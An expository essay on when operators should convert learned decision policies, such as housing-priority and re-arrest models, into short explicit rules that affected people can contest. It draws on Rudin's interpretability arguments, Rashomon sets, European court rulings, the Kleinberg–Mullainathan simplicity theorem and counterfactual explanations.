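# Turning learned AI decision policies into rules that affected people can contest

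## What a learned decision policy is and what contesting it involves

Banks, employers and public authorities often make the same decision about thousands of people, such as whether to grant a loan, an interview, a benefit or a flat. A *policy* here is a mapping from what is known about a case to a decision. Officials have long written policies by hand, as eligibility rules or points tables. More and more *operators*, the companies and public bodies that use a policy to decide, now have a computer fit one to past data instead. The result can have hundreds of inputs and thousands of branches, too many for anyone to read, so a person who is refused has little basis for disputing the decision. One remedy is to compress the policy into a short rule that people can check against their own case and contest.

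### A city with too few flats

In an invented city, Aldport, about 3,000 households are on the list for social housing, and about 500 flats come free each year. The city uses a model trained on ten years of its own records. The model uses about 200 items of data on each household, such as rent arrears, past addresses and hospital visits, to estimate the chance that the household will be in a shelter or on the street within a year. The city ranks households by this estimate. Those above 40% go on the offer list and the rest wait. The city sends Marta, who has two children and no home, a letter telling her to wait.

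This is a *learned policy*, which a computer has fitted to data or found by trial and error. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write such decisions, in simplified notation, as "offer if *p*(*x*) > *t*". The record *x* is what the operator holds on the person, and it may be inaccurate. The model's estimate *p* may also be wrong. The operator chose the threshold *t* based on how much risk of error to accept.

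Aldport has a real counterpart in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2019 the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, and about 800 units became available, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Since August 2020 the county has ranked households with a score from 1 to 10. The score now draws on four random forests (models that combine the answers of many decision trees). Each forecasts one kind of harm over the next twelve months if the household stays unhoused: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency-room visits, or further homelessness. The department's methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), lists nearly 800 candidate inputs, including 316 about behavioural health. Families with a score of 7 or more and single people with a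 10 are the most likely to get a place.

The score is only part of the decision. A county coordinator makes the referral, and staff can take a case to a conference if the score does not fit what the person has told them. For the roughly 5% of people with too little data on file, staff use a questionnaire. All of this belongs to the *deployed policy*, the one that decides people's cases, so a rule that matched only the forests would leave part of it out.

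### What an explicit rule looks like

An *explicit rule* is a decision procedure short enough to publish and apply by hand. Aldport could use a small decision tree, which is a set of questions where each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. This one asks first whether the household has a home, and then one further question. It has four endings, one to a line:

1. No home now, and homeless for six months or more: offer.
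2. No home now, and homeless for less than six months: wait.
3. Has a home, and a court has ordered eviction: offer.
4. Has a home, and no court has ordered eviction: wait.

Or the city could use a points table, with an offer for any household that reaches six points:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| No home now | 4 |
| A court has ordered eviction | 3 |
| At least one child under five | 2 |
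| An illness that the present housing makes worse | 2 |
| Each full year on the list, up to three | 1 |

English councils run schemes much like this second one. Shelter's *Local authority allocation schemes* explains that some rank applicants by points for different categories of need, often with extra points for time spent waiting. Others sort applicants into a few broad bands, which Shelter says are generally easier for applicants to understand.

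A computer can produce such rules too. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice, where courts use forecasts of re-arrest. It prints a rule list that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. These rules are the entire model, and its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that needs more than 130 factors.

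A policy can take the form of a tree or a table without being explicit. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the decision trees that stand in for a neural network have about 1,800 branching points each, even at the smaller of two sizes. Allegheny County's last step is a points table in which the top band of the jail forecast earns 5 points and the top band of the homelessness forecast earns 15. But every line of that table requires the output of a random forest, so applicants could not fill it in themselves.

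### Replacing the policy or describing it

Suppose Aldport already runs its model and now wants the four-line tree. *Policy distillation* means fitting a simpler policy to the decisions of a more complex one. The city would run the model on, say, 20,000 past applications, store each decision, and have a computer search for the small tree that reproduces as many of those decisions as possible. The search ignores what later happened to the households, so the tree can copy the model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Fidelity* is the share of cases in a stated population for which the rule and the deployed policy reach the same decision.

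The city can then use the tree in one of two ways. It can switch the model off and use the tree to make decisions. The tree is then a *replacement rule*, and it describes the decisions correctly because they follow from it. Or the city can keep the model and publish the tree as an account of how the model behaves. This makes the tree a *surrogate rule*, which can be wrong about the decisions because they still come from the model.

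Distilled rules vary in how closely they match the original policy. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a neural network that switches connections in a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. The rate could differ for a housing list, but at 78.3% Aldport's published rule would misstate the decision for about 650 of its 3,000 households. Rudin objects more generally that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

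Exact agreement is possible in some cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of cases from agreement on every case in the domain, and cites a proof that for any random forest, there is a single tree that gives the same output in every case. The proof concerns the smallest such tree, but even that tree may be far too large to print on a leaflet.

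A fidelity figure therefore means different things in the two settings. Suppose fidelity is 90% across 3,000 households. If the tree replaces the model, 300 households get a different decision from the one the model would have given them. This changes the policy, for better or worse, but the published rule still describes it correctly. If the tree is a surrogate, all 3,000 households keep the model's decision, but the published account is false for 300 of them.

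A surrogate that matches every one of the model's decisions can still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin's example is a re-arrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race, a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that the model predicts arrest because someone is black. In Aldport, the tree might show a court order as the reason for a decision when the model used rent arrears.

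Marta has been homeless for seven months, so line 1 of the tree gives her an offer. If the tree is the replacement rule, her letter is a mistake and she can prove it with one sheet of paper. If the tree is a surrogate, the city can reply that it only summarizes the model that decided her case, and that the model put her at 31%.

### What a person can contest

To *contest* a decision is to challenge its facts, how someone applied the rule, or the rule itself, before someone who can change the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. It treats defence of the whole model separately, as justification. It also distinguishes contesting from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time.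 Recourse assumes the refusal was sound, whereas a person who contests it suspects it was wrong.

To contest a decision on any ground, a person must know that the decision was made and that there is a way to contest it, have some information about it, and have a route to a review, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) sets out. The information they need depends on what they dispute.

**The facts.** Aldport's file counts a three-month hostel stay as a tenancy and so shows Marta as homeless for four months. She needs to see the file to find this out. A *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change in her data would have changed the decision, is a poor substitute. Huang and Grote give the example of a bank that rejects a mortgage applicant because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to concern that ratio.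 Asking the applicant to confirm the record is easier and covers every entry.

Marta also needs to know whether the correction matters. The tree shows her that it does, because seven months moves her from line 2 to line 1. With the learned model, somebody has to run the model again on the corrected file. This is why Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have "what-if" access, the right to test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

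Errors are also more likely to affect a decision when it depends on more facts. Rudin points out that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all surveys with 130 factors will contain at least one. Each path through Aldport's tree uses two facts, so at the same rate about 2% of households would have an error that could affect their decision. When Allegheny County consulted on its score, participants feared that the data warehouse might hold inaccurate information about clients.

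Marta can also contest how the rule was applied. Suppose the file correctly shows seven months, but a clerk or a line of code has put her under line 2. To show this, she needs the rule in force, the facts it was applied to and the resulting decision, so that she can redo the step herself. English councils already offer this kind of review. In *Your Right to Review*, North West Leicestershire District Council promises that someone who had no part in the original decision will check whether it followed the council's published policy. With a learned policy, the equivalent check is to run the same model on the same file, which requires access to the model. A surrogate rule doesn't help, because a mismatch between the rule and the decision may only mean that the rule describes the model poorly.

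**The rule itself.** Lines 2 and 3 of the tree treat a family worse just after it is evicted than just before. A family under a court order gets an offer. If bailiffs evict the family before a flat is available, it has been homeless for only one day, so line 2 applies and it has to wait. Anyone who reads the four lines carefully can find this reversal, but in a 200-input model it could go unnoticed for years.

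After finding a bad line, Marta still needs the city's reasons for it and figures on how it affects all applicants to argue that the city should change it. She also needs a forum with power over the rule, which a reviewer bound by the published policy does not have. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, likewise concludes that descriptive explanations lack the normative basis that contesting requires. A rule can be clear but indefensible, as in a hand-made parole score from 1928, recalled by Rudin, that gave people points towards a prediction of violation for being a "recent immigrant".

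One common complaint falls between these grounds. Marta may have a letter from her landlord that would persuade any housing officer, but the policy may have no input for it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a letter overruling evidence and argue that it should be able to overturn a decision even if the model handled its inputs correctly. Marta's complaint is that the rule takes too little into account, at least for her, even though her file contains no error and nobody has misapplied anything. She needs a right to submit the letter and an official with discretion to act on it.

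Lawyers separated these grounds long before anyone ranked tenants by computer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York quoted one example in *Viverito v. Smith* (1979), a New York welfare regulation that continued a claimant's payments until the hearing decision. The exception was when the department had determined that the dispute was about state policy, rather than about fact, judgment, or whether officials had correctly applied the policy to the case. A claimant who challenged the policy itself could therefore lose the payments while waiting for a decision.

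### The question and three answers

Views differ on when an operator should turn a learned policy that governs resources or access into an explicit rule. Rudin and others hold that an explicit rule should make the decision, at least where it performs as well as the learned policy. Others would keep the learned policy and explain each decision to the person concerned. They can cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), who argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simple prediction rules turn a group's disadvantage into bias against it. Work by Tajouri and colleagues lends support to a third view, that the form of the model matters less than whether the operator can justify its decisions and gives people a fair procedure for challenging them.

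## The view that an explicit rule should make the decision

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants operators to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use models that people can read instead. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that a surrogate rule makes the model unnecessary if it always matches the model, and otherwise gives some people a false account of their own case, which they have no way of detecting.

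That alone does not show that the explicit rule should decide. If Aldport's model kept far more families off the street than any short rule could, the city might reasonably keep the model and accept a leaflet that is wrong for one household in fifty. So the view also depends on how well short rules perform, and on whether people have a claim to know the rule that binds them even when it performs somewhat worse than the model.

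### The trouble with a separate explanation

A surrogate model that misrepresents the original can lead people to challenge the wrong thing. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts re-arrest. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, COMPAS could still be unfair, but a defendant who relied on the linear model might have spent a hearing attacking something that COMPAS does not do.

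Officials also need to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to add that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A housing officer in Aldport would have the same difficulty with the letter from Marta's landlord. If the model puts her at 31%, the officer cannot tell whether that figure already reflects the landlord's threat indirectly, through her rent arrears. With the points table, the officer can see that no line covers the threat.

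### How a computer finds a short rule

Older methods build a tree or rule list one condition at a time, always taking the condition that helps most at that moment. Rudin warns that they may end up with 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. The algorithm behind the Florida rule list, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), instead looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

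λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a list with three rules and 34% errors has a value of 0.37. A list with ten rules would need an error rate below 27% to have a lower value. CORELS uses theorems to discard large families of lists that cannot contain the best one, because trying every list could take impractically long. On the Florida data, it finished in under a minute with a proof that no other list of the permitted kind had a lower value.

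The proof matters when people dispute whether short rules are good enough. If an ordinary method produces a poor short rule, the method may have missed a better one. An optimal search excludes that possibility, so the operator knows that the poor result is due to the form of the rule or the data.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes a test of how stable such rules are. The researchers limited the search to age and prior convictions, set λ at 0.005, and ran it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Every run produced the same list. A rule that changed with every small change in the data would be hard to plan around or defend.

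The Florida list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS from surveys, so it is not a learned policy. Matching it therefore does not show that three rules match the best model a computer could fit. For that comparison, Rudin relies on other studies of re-arrest, in which standard machine learning and readable models were about equally accurate across many definitions of re-arrest and many types of crime. An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced one of these readable models, a points table with five lines. The table adds points for prior arrests and for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one point for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

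### Why an accurate short rule often exists

Rudin and colleagues explain results like these with the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one on a given dataset. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well.

To see how such a set arises, suppose Aldport has records on 1,000 past households that received no offer and knows two facts about each. These facts divide the households into four types, with 250 households in each.

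| Homeless six months or more | Serious illness | On the street within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 200 of 250 |
| Yes | No | 130 of 250 |
| No | Yes | 130 of 250 |
| No | No | 50 of 250 |

A policy assigns "offer" or "wait" to each of the four types, so there are 16 possible policies. The most accurate one offers a flat to anybody who meets either condition, and it is correct for 660 households, or 66%. Offering only to the long-term homeless is correct for 65%, as is offering only to the ill, and requiring both conditions is correct for 64%. Every other policy is far less accurate, because changing the decision for the top or bottom row lowers accuracy by 15 points. With a tolerance of two points, the Rashomon set therefore has four members, two of which need only one question.

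The shorter rule is in the set only because the outcomes are noisy. If everyone in the first three rows ended up on the street and nobody in the last row did, the best policy would be right every time, and changing its decision for any row would lower accuracy by 25 points. The set would then contain only that policy, which needs both questions.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the general argument. It treats every model as a point, with models that predict alike lying close together. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set, which is the set of good models, contains a ball of radius δ, then the simple model nearest the ball's centre is inside the ball and is therefore a good model. If the set contains four such balls that do not overlap, it contains at least four simple models. The argument applies only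 if there is enough noise to make the set large and simple models can come close to the complex ones.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, report that for tables of data in criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education, the good models often make up a large fraction of all the models considered. They show that noisier data enlarge this fraction through the choices analysts usually make in training. They also give reasons why the good models tend to disagree more as the outcomes get noisier. In the Aldport example, Marta has been homeless for seven months and is not ill. One of the 65% rules gives her a flat and the other does not. Their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either rule, so somebody has to choose on other grounds. With an explicit rule, the city has to make that choice in public.

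The noise that lets a short rule match a complex model also limits the accuracy of every model, so an operator that gives up its complex model for this reason was never getting very good forecasts from it. In the example, even the best policy is wrong about a third of the households.

Operators can get some idea of whether they are in this position before they start a hard search. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recommends first running several standard methods. If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and a readable model is worth looking for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes clear that this is a rule of thumb based on a correlation. It also notes that a Rashomon set can contain models with other desirable properties, such as fairness or monotonicity (the output moves in only one direction as some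 input rises). Aldport could use a monotonicity condition to repair its tree, by accepting only trees in which losing a home never lowers a family's priority. More recent work, including *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), concerns efficient ways to compute Rashomon sets of decision trees. With such a set, a council could compare several good trees instead of accepting the one the software happened to return.

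### Where the claim holds

The claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables whose columns stand for age, income or number of arrests. Rudin says that once such data is properly prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between neural networks or random forests and much simpler models. Credit, benefits and housing files mostly contain this kind of data.

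Rudin also objects to the usual way of measuring the difference, running several algorithms once on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the fixed data. The larger gains came when the team could read a model, notice a problem with the data or an assumption, fix it and run the model again. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models, which use few features.

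Images are a harder case, because Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains there, though she argues that researchers can still build some kinds of interpretability into the models. But she also counts some models as interpretable that are not explicit rules in the sense used here. A radiologist may be able to follow a network that classifies an X-ray by comparing parts of it with known examples, but no patient could apply it by hand.

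### Knowing the rule in advance

Lawyers and philosophers prefer explicit rules for a different reason, which is that people should be able to find out what rule binds them and plan around it. This reason would hold even if explicit rules were slightly less accurate.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argues that automated systems combine two procedures that American administrative law keeps separate. An agency must give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, and it must make general rules through a process open to public participation. Programmers inevitably alter a regulation when they turn it into code, so they make policy that neither the public nor the courts can review, and the same code then decides individual cases. A claimant may therefore prepare for a hearing by reading a regulation that differs from the rule in the software.

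Citron was writing about software that is meant to carry out written rules. With a learned policy, there may be no written rule to compare the software with, because training determines which circumstances count and how much. If Aldport adopted a four-line tree, its council could argue about each line before using it. Citron's own remedies don't require agencies to give up complex systems, though. They include closer quality control and more transparency about the rules inside the software. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article Citron co-wrote, recommends that agencies adopt such tools only when the tools strengthen the grounds of the agency's legitimacy.

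The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a similar claim on *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to have a say in the rules, arrange one's conduct to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. It matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that have power over their prospects. One of Vredenburgh's examples is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. As a result, people with seasonal work seemed to have earned more than they had in fortnights when they earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct false debts without an explanation of how the system had handled their own file.

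Vredenburgh is less strict than Rudin, and generally allows an institution to let a complex algorithm decide and to explain it with a surrogate made of simpler rules. The exception is high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements, where the right to explanation excludes opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. For high-stakes decisions that distribute benefits, Vredenburgh allows more abstract explanations, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. Which standard applies to Marta therefore depends on whether a flat in Aldport is something she is owed or a benefit she competes for.

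The general permission for surrogates is in tension with another of Vredenburgh's premises, that false explanations are useless or harmful. People who act on a false explanation change their behaviour and do no better. Vredenburgh answers that rules can explain and justify decisions even if they are only approximately true of a complex process, and that free experts can help people use them. That may be enough for somebody who wants to know roughly what the city prioritises, but it is little help to Marta, who meets the published conditions and has still been told to wait.

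Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. They argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. A rule that replaces the learned policy avoids at least part of the feasibility problem, because the operator publishes one text for everybody and does not have to explain each decision.

### What the French and Italian courts required

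In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, considered a law that allowed public bodies to base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone. The senators who challenged the law argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so the administration would not know which rules had produced a decision and could not publish them beforehand.

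The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law, reasoning that the algorithm applies rules and criteria that the responsible body has defined in advance. It listed several safeguards. The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If the administration cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who appeals to the administration must get an answer that does not rest solely on the algorithm. These decisions may not use sensitive data, including health data. The responsible body must also understand the processing, and any changes in it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The court concluded from this last duty that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without that body's control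 and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

This is narrower than a ban on learned policies. A model that the city trains once, checks and then freezes does not revise its own rules. A city could also avoid the restrictions on purely automated decisions by having an official take a real part in each one. But the duty to explain in detail would be hard to meet for a model with 200 inputs and thousands of branches, and in France the hospital visits in Aldport's data would be enough to rule out purely automated decisions.

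The Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, set out in more detail what people must be able to know. Its judgment no. 2270 of 8 April 2019 concerned secondary-school teachers whom the education ministry had hired through an automated procedure. The software sent them to distant provinces and to types of school where they had never taught, while teachers below them in the ranking later got posts near home. The court said that authorities should generally encourage automation for large, standardised procedures with objective criteria. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. Such a rule must be *conoscibile*, or knowable, in all its aspects: who made it and how, how it produces decisions, what priorities it sets and which data it uses. Explanations must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in a form that citizens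 and judges can read, and judges must be able to review the rule fully. The teachers won because nobody could understand how the software had allocated the posts, which the court held was enough to invalidate the procedure.

Judgment no. 8472 of 13 December 2019 concerned teacher transfers. The ministry argued that its algorithm merely put official directives into mathematical form. The court answered that an administration must prove, not just assume, that the software follows the law. It also rejected software companies' confidentiality claims as a barrier to transparency. Unlike in the April case, where the teachers had shown particular breaches of the law, the lack of transparency was itself the fault. The judgment set out three principles: people must be able to know and understand the algorithm, it must not be the only decision-maker, and it must not discriminate.

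Both Italian cases concerned software meant to apply rules that a legislature or ministry had already written. The statute required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferences in order, so it was at least possible to translate the formula faithfully into a legal rule. A learned policy may have no such rule behind it, and a short translation of it is a surrogate, with all the faults that Rudin finds in surrogates. The Consiglio di Stato wanted people to be able to check whether the outcomes comply with the law, and a description that is false for some outcomes does not allow that. A judge could still read the knowability requirement as satisfied by a good surrogate.

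Later Italian law has mostly built on these rulings. The legislature put the three principles into the 2023 public contracts code. Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples, Sec. III* reports a 2022 case in which the agricultural payments agency AGEA had used an algorithm to recalculate a farm subsidy and demanded part of it back. The court held that using an algorithm never lowers the protections of administrative procedure, including the duty to give reasons. Marongiu, in *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023*, describes a limit to this line of cases. The tribunal ruled that software for placing substitute teachers belongs to the ministry's role as an employer, so disputes over it go to the ordinary courts, although to the teachers it may look much like the software in the 2019 cases. Iorio (2026), who reads the Consiglio di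 Stato's decisions alongside Italy's 2025 AI law, treats human oversight as indispensable, and a readable rule does not provide that oversight by itself.

### When no short rule is accurate enough

Some tasks may have no accurate simple model, and the case for replacing a black box looks much weaker for those tasks. Rudin responds partly by asking for proof that no such model exists. Under one proposal, an operator could not deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model with the same performance exists. A milder version would only require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Either way, the operator would have to try readable methods. Rudin points out that many organisations have no analysts trained to build readable models, and that companies can lose money by building them, since it is hard to charge for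 each use of a three-rule list that anybody can copy.

For photographs, recordings and free text, the objection is often right. An operator may still be able to divide the task between a model and a rule. Aldport could let a model read doctors' letters and record whether an applicant has an illness that the present housing makes worse, and then apply its points table to the answer. An applicant who disagreed could bring a doctor to dispute that one finding. Applicants cannot challenge Allegheny County's points table this way, because a document cannot disprove a forecast.

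A complex model still clearly performs better on some tasks with ordinary tables of data. Rudin had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box after working in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. That is one researcher's experience, and the proposed ban makes an exception for such a case anyway. Overall accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem against simple rules is relevant to this problem. A defender of explicit rules therefore has to argue that being able to know the rule is worth some wrong decisions.

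How many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for a readable rule is a matter of judgment. If the tree sent two more offers in every hundred to households that would have managed without, Aldport would misallocate ten more flats a year. The city would have to weigh those ten against the mistakes that people can catch only when they can read the rule, such as the hostel stay that its file recorded as a tenancy. A test on past records misses those mistakes because it treats the records as correct.

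## The view that the learned policy should stay and each decision be explained

A short rule ignores most of what an operator knows about a person. Defenders of the learned policy argue that this harms people whose strongest claim rests on a fact the rule omits, and that a disadvantaged group may suffer most. Their mathematical argument comes from the computer scientist Kleinberg and the economist Mullainathan, who try to prove that simplifying a rule reduces fairness as well as accuracy, though they do not tell operators to avoid short rules.

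### A lottery among unequal cases

Suppose 100 households in Aldport meet line 1 of the tree, because they have no home and have been homeless for at least six months, but only 50 flats are free. The tree treats all 100 alike, so the city draws lots. Need here means the chance that a household will be in a shelter or on the street within a year.

| Need | Disadvantaged households | Other households |
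|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 40 |

Under the short rule, the lottery gives flats to households with an average need of 0.6, and on average 40% of them are disadvantaged. If the city asks one more question that separates the two rows, such as whether anyone in the household is seriously ill, it can give all 50 flats to households in the first row. Average need among recipients then rises to 0.9 and the disadvantaged share to 60%.

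This illustrates the loss that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe, but it does not prove that every short rule causes it. The result is also easy to get with these numbers, because the disadvantaged households are the neediest. The theorem concerns the harder case, in which disadvantaged people are less common among those with the strongest claims, as is often true in lending or college admissions.

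### The theorem

In the model, each applicant has a record *x* of yes-or-no features and belongs to either an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function *f*(*x*) gives the applicant's true value for the decision, for example the chance of repaying a loan. Two applicants with the same record have the same value, whatever their group.

The theorem needs two conditions. Write μ(*x*, A) for the share of all applicants who have record *x* and belong to A, and likewise for D. The *disadvantage condition* is that whenever *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′),

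μ(*x*, A) / μ(*x*, D) > μ(*x*′, A) / μ(*x*′, D).

In words, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants keeps rising with value. The *genericity condition* rules out coincidental ties, so different records have different values and different sets of records have different averages.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, and the rule assigns everyone in a cell the cell's true average value. At least one cell must contain people of different value. Small decision trees and rules that drop some of the variables fit this definition. The operator fills its places from the highest-valued cell down. *Efficiency* is the average value of the people admitted, and *equity* is the share of them who belong to D.

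Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule there is another rule that does at least as well on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number. An operator that cares only about these two measures therefore never has a reason to prefer the simple rule, however it weighs them.

A lending example shows how the proof works. A bank has 100 applicants and can make 50 loans.

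| Chance of repaying | Group D | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 20 |

The simplest rule puts everyone in one cell and draws lots, which gives an average chance of repaying of 0.6 and a D share of 40%. Ranking by the true chance of repaying raises the average to 0.9 but cuts the D share to 20%, so it improves efficiency but reduces equity. In the rule used in the proof, the bank first lends to the ten D applicants with a 0.9 chance, then draws lots among the other 90 applicants for the remaining 40 loans. Compared with the simplest rule, this raises the average to about 0.63 and the D share to about 47%.

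The general proof uses a similar move for any simple rule. If a mixed cell contains both groups, it has either a D applicant whose value is above the cell's average or an A applicant whose value is below it, and the move is to put some of those applicants in a cell of their own. The difficult case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must give some A applicant a higher score than a D applicant with the same record, and correcting that gives the improvement.

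They prove a second theorem, about rules that ignore group membership. In the lending example, A applicants have an average chance of 0.7 and D applicants 0.45. A bank that can see the full record learns nothing more from a person's group. But if the bank discards the record and cares only about repayment, it can do better than the lottery by lending only to A applicants, so simplifying the rule gives the bank a reason to discriminate.

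Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks to job applicants increased significantly after the bans. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives only limited support to a learned policy, because it proves that some more complex rule beats the simple one, and the model an operator already has may not be that rule. In the lending example, even a model that forecast repayment perfectly would halve the D share. The rule that improved both measures treated two applicants with the same 0.9 chance of repaying differently because of their group. No rule that ignores group could have improved both, since 80% of the good risks belong to A and any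 change that improves repayment also shifts loans towards A.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow the use of group membership because the groups in their model need not be legally protected. A college may lawfully favour applicants from poor districts, for instance. Where the law forbids an operator to consider the group, part of the promised improvement may be impossible.

The size of the gain is also unknown. The proof often works by moving only a tiny fraction of the applicants with a given record, which shows that an improvement exists but not whether anyone would notice it. In the housing example the gain was large, but the city got it by adding one question to the tree, which would still fit on a leaflet. The theorem implies that the city could keep improving the tree, but each new question might produce a smaller gain.

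The result requires more than a lower average value in the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which that group has the lower average but is over-represented at the very top, and in that case there is a simple rule that cannot be improved on both counts. They also leave open whether the result holds for weighted sums, the family that includes points tables. Their proof requires each score to equal the average value of the people who receive it, which need not be true of a weighted sum.

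Supporters of explicit rules reply, more basically, that the theorem compares *f*, a function whose values are known for every record, with coarser versions of *f*, and Aldport has no such function. Its model and tree are both estimates from past records. The genericity condition guarantees that pooling different people loses something, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that dropping a variable with no effect on *f* would not be a real simplification. In noisy data, the variables a short rule drops may have effects too small to measure, which is why a Rashomon set can contain a short rule that performs as well as any complex one. The learned policy also pools people, because the usual training methods stop adding detail when the data no longer support it.

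An operator therefore has to check whether people its short rule treats alike have measurably different outcomes, because the theorem alone does not settle the matter. If they do, and no short rule can separate them, the case for keeping the complex model is strong, and the operator then needs a way to explain the model's decisions.

### Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation can be useful without describing how the model works. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent if her income had been £45,000. They propose that operators give such explanations for both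 favourable and unfavourable decisions, even if an official took part in deciding.

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for a record *x*′ that is close to the applicant's real record *x* but gets the desired result. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *f* is the operator's model, not the true function of the theorem, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needed. The squared term, weighted by λ, penalizes missing that score, and *d* measures how far the altered record is from the real one. In practice the computer raises λ in steps until the altered record's score is close enough to *y*′.

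A model simple enough to work by hand shows what the parts do. Suppose a bank estimates the chance of repayment as

0.55 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends at 0.80 or above. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 0.65. To compare changes in income with changes in debt, the bank divides each change by the amount that the item typically varies among applicants, say £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt.

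With λ at 10, leaving the record unchanged gives a penalty of 10 × 0.15², or 0.225. Raising income to £45,000 removes the penalty but adds 1.5 in distance, so the search returns the unchanged record, which is useless. With λ at 1,000, the penalty for leaving the record unchanged is 22.5, and the search raises income to £44,500, which leaves the score just below the required level. Higher values of λ bring income as close to £45,000 as the bank likes.

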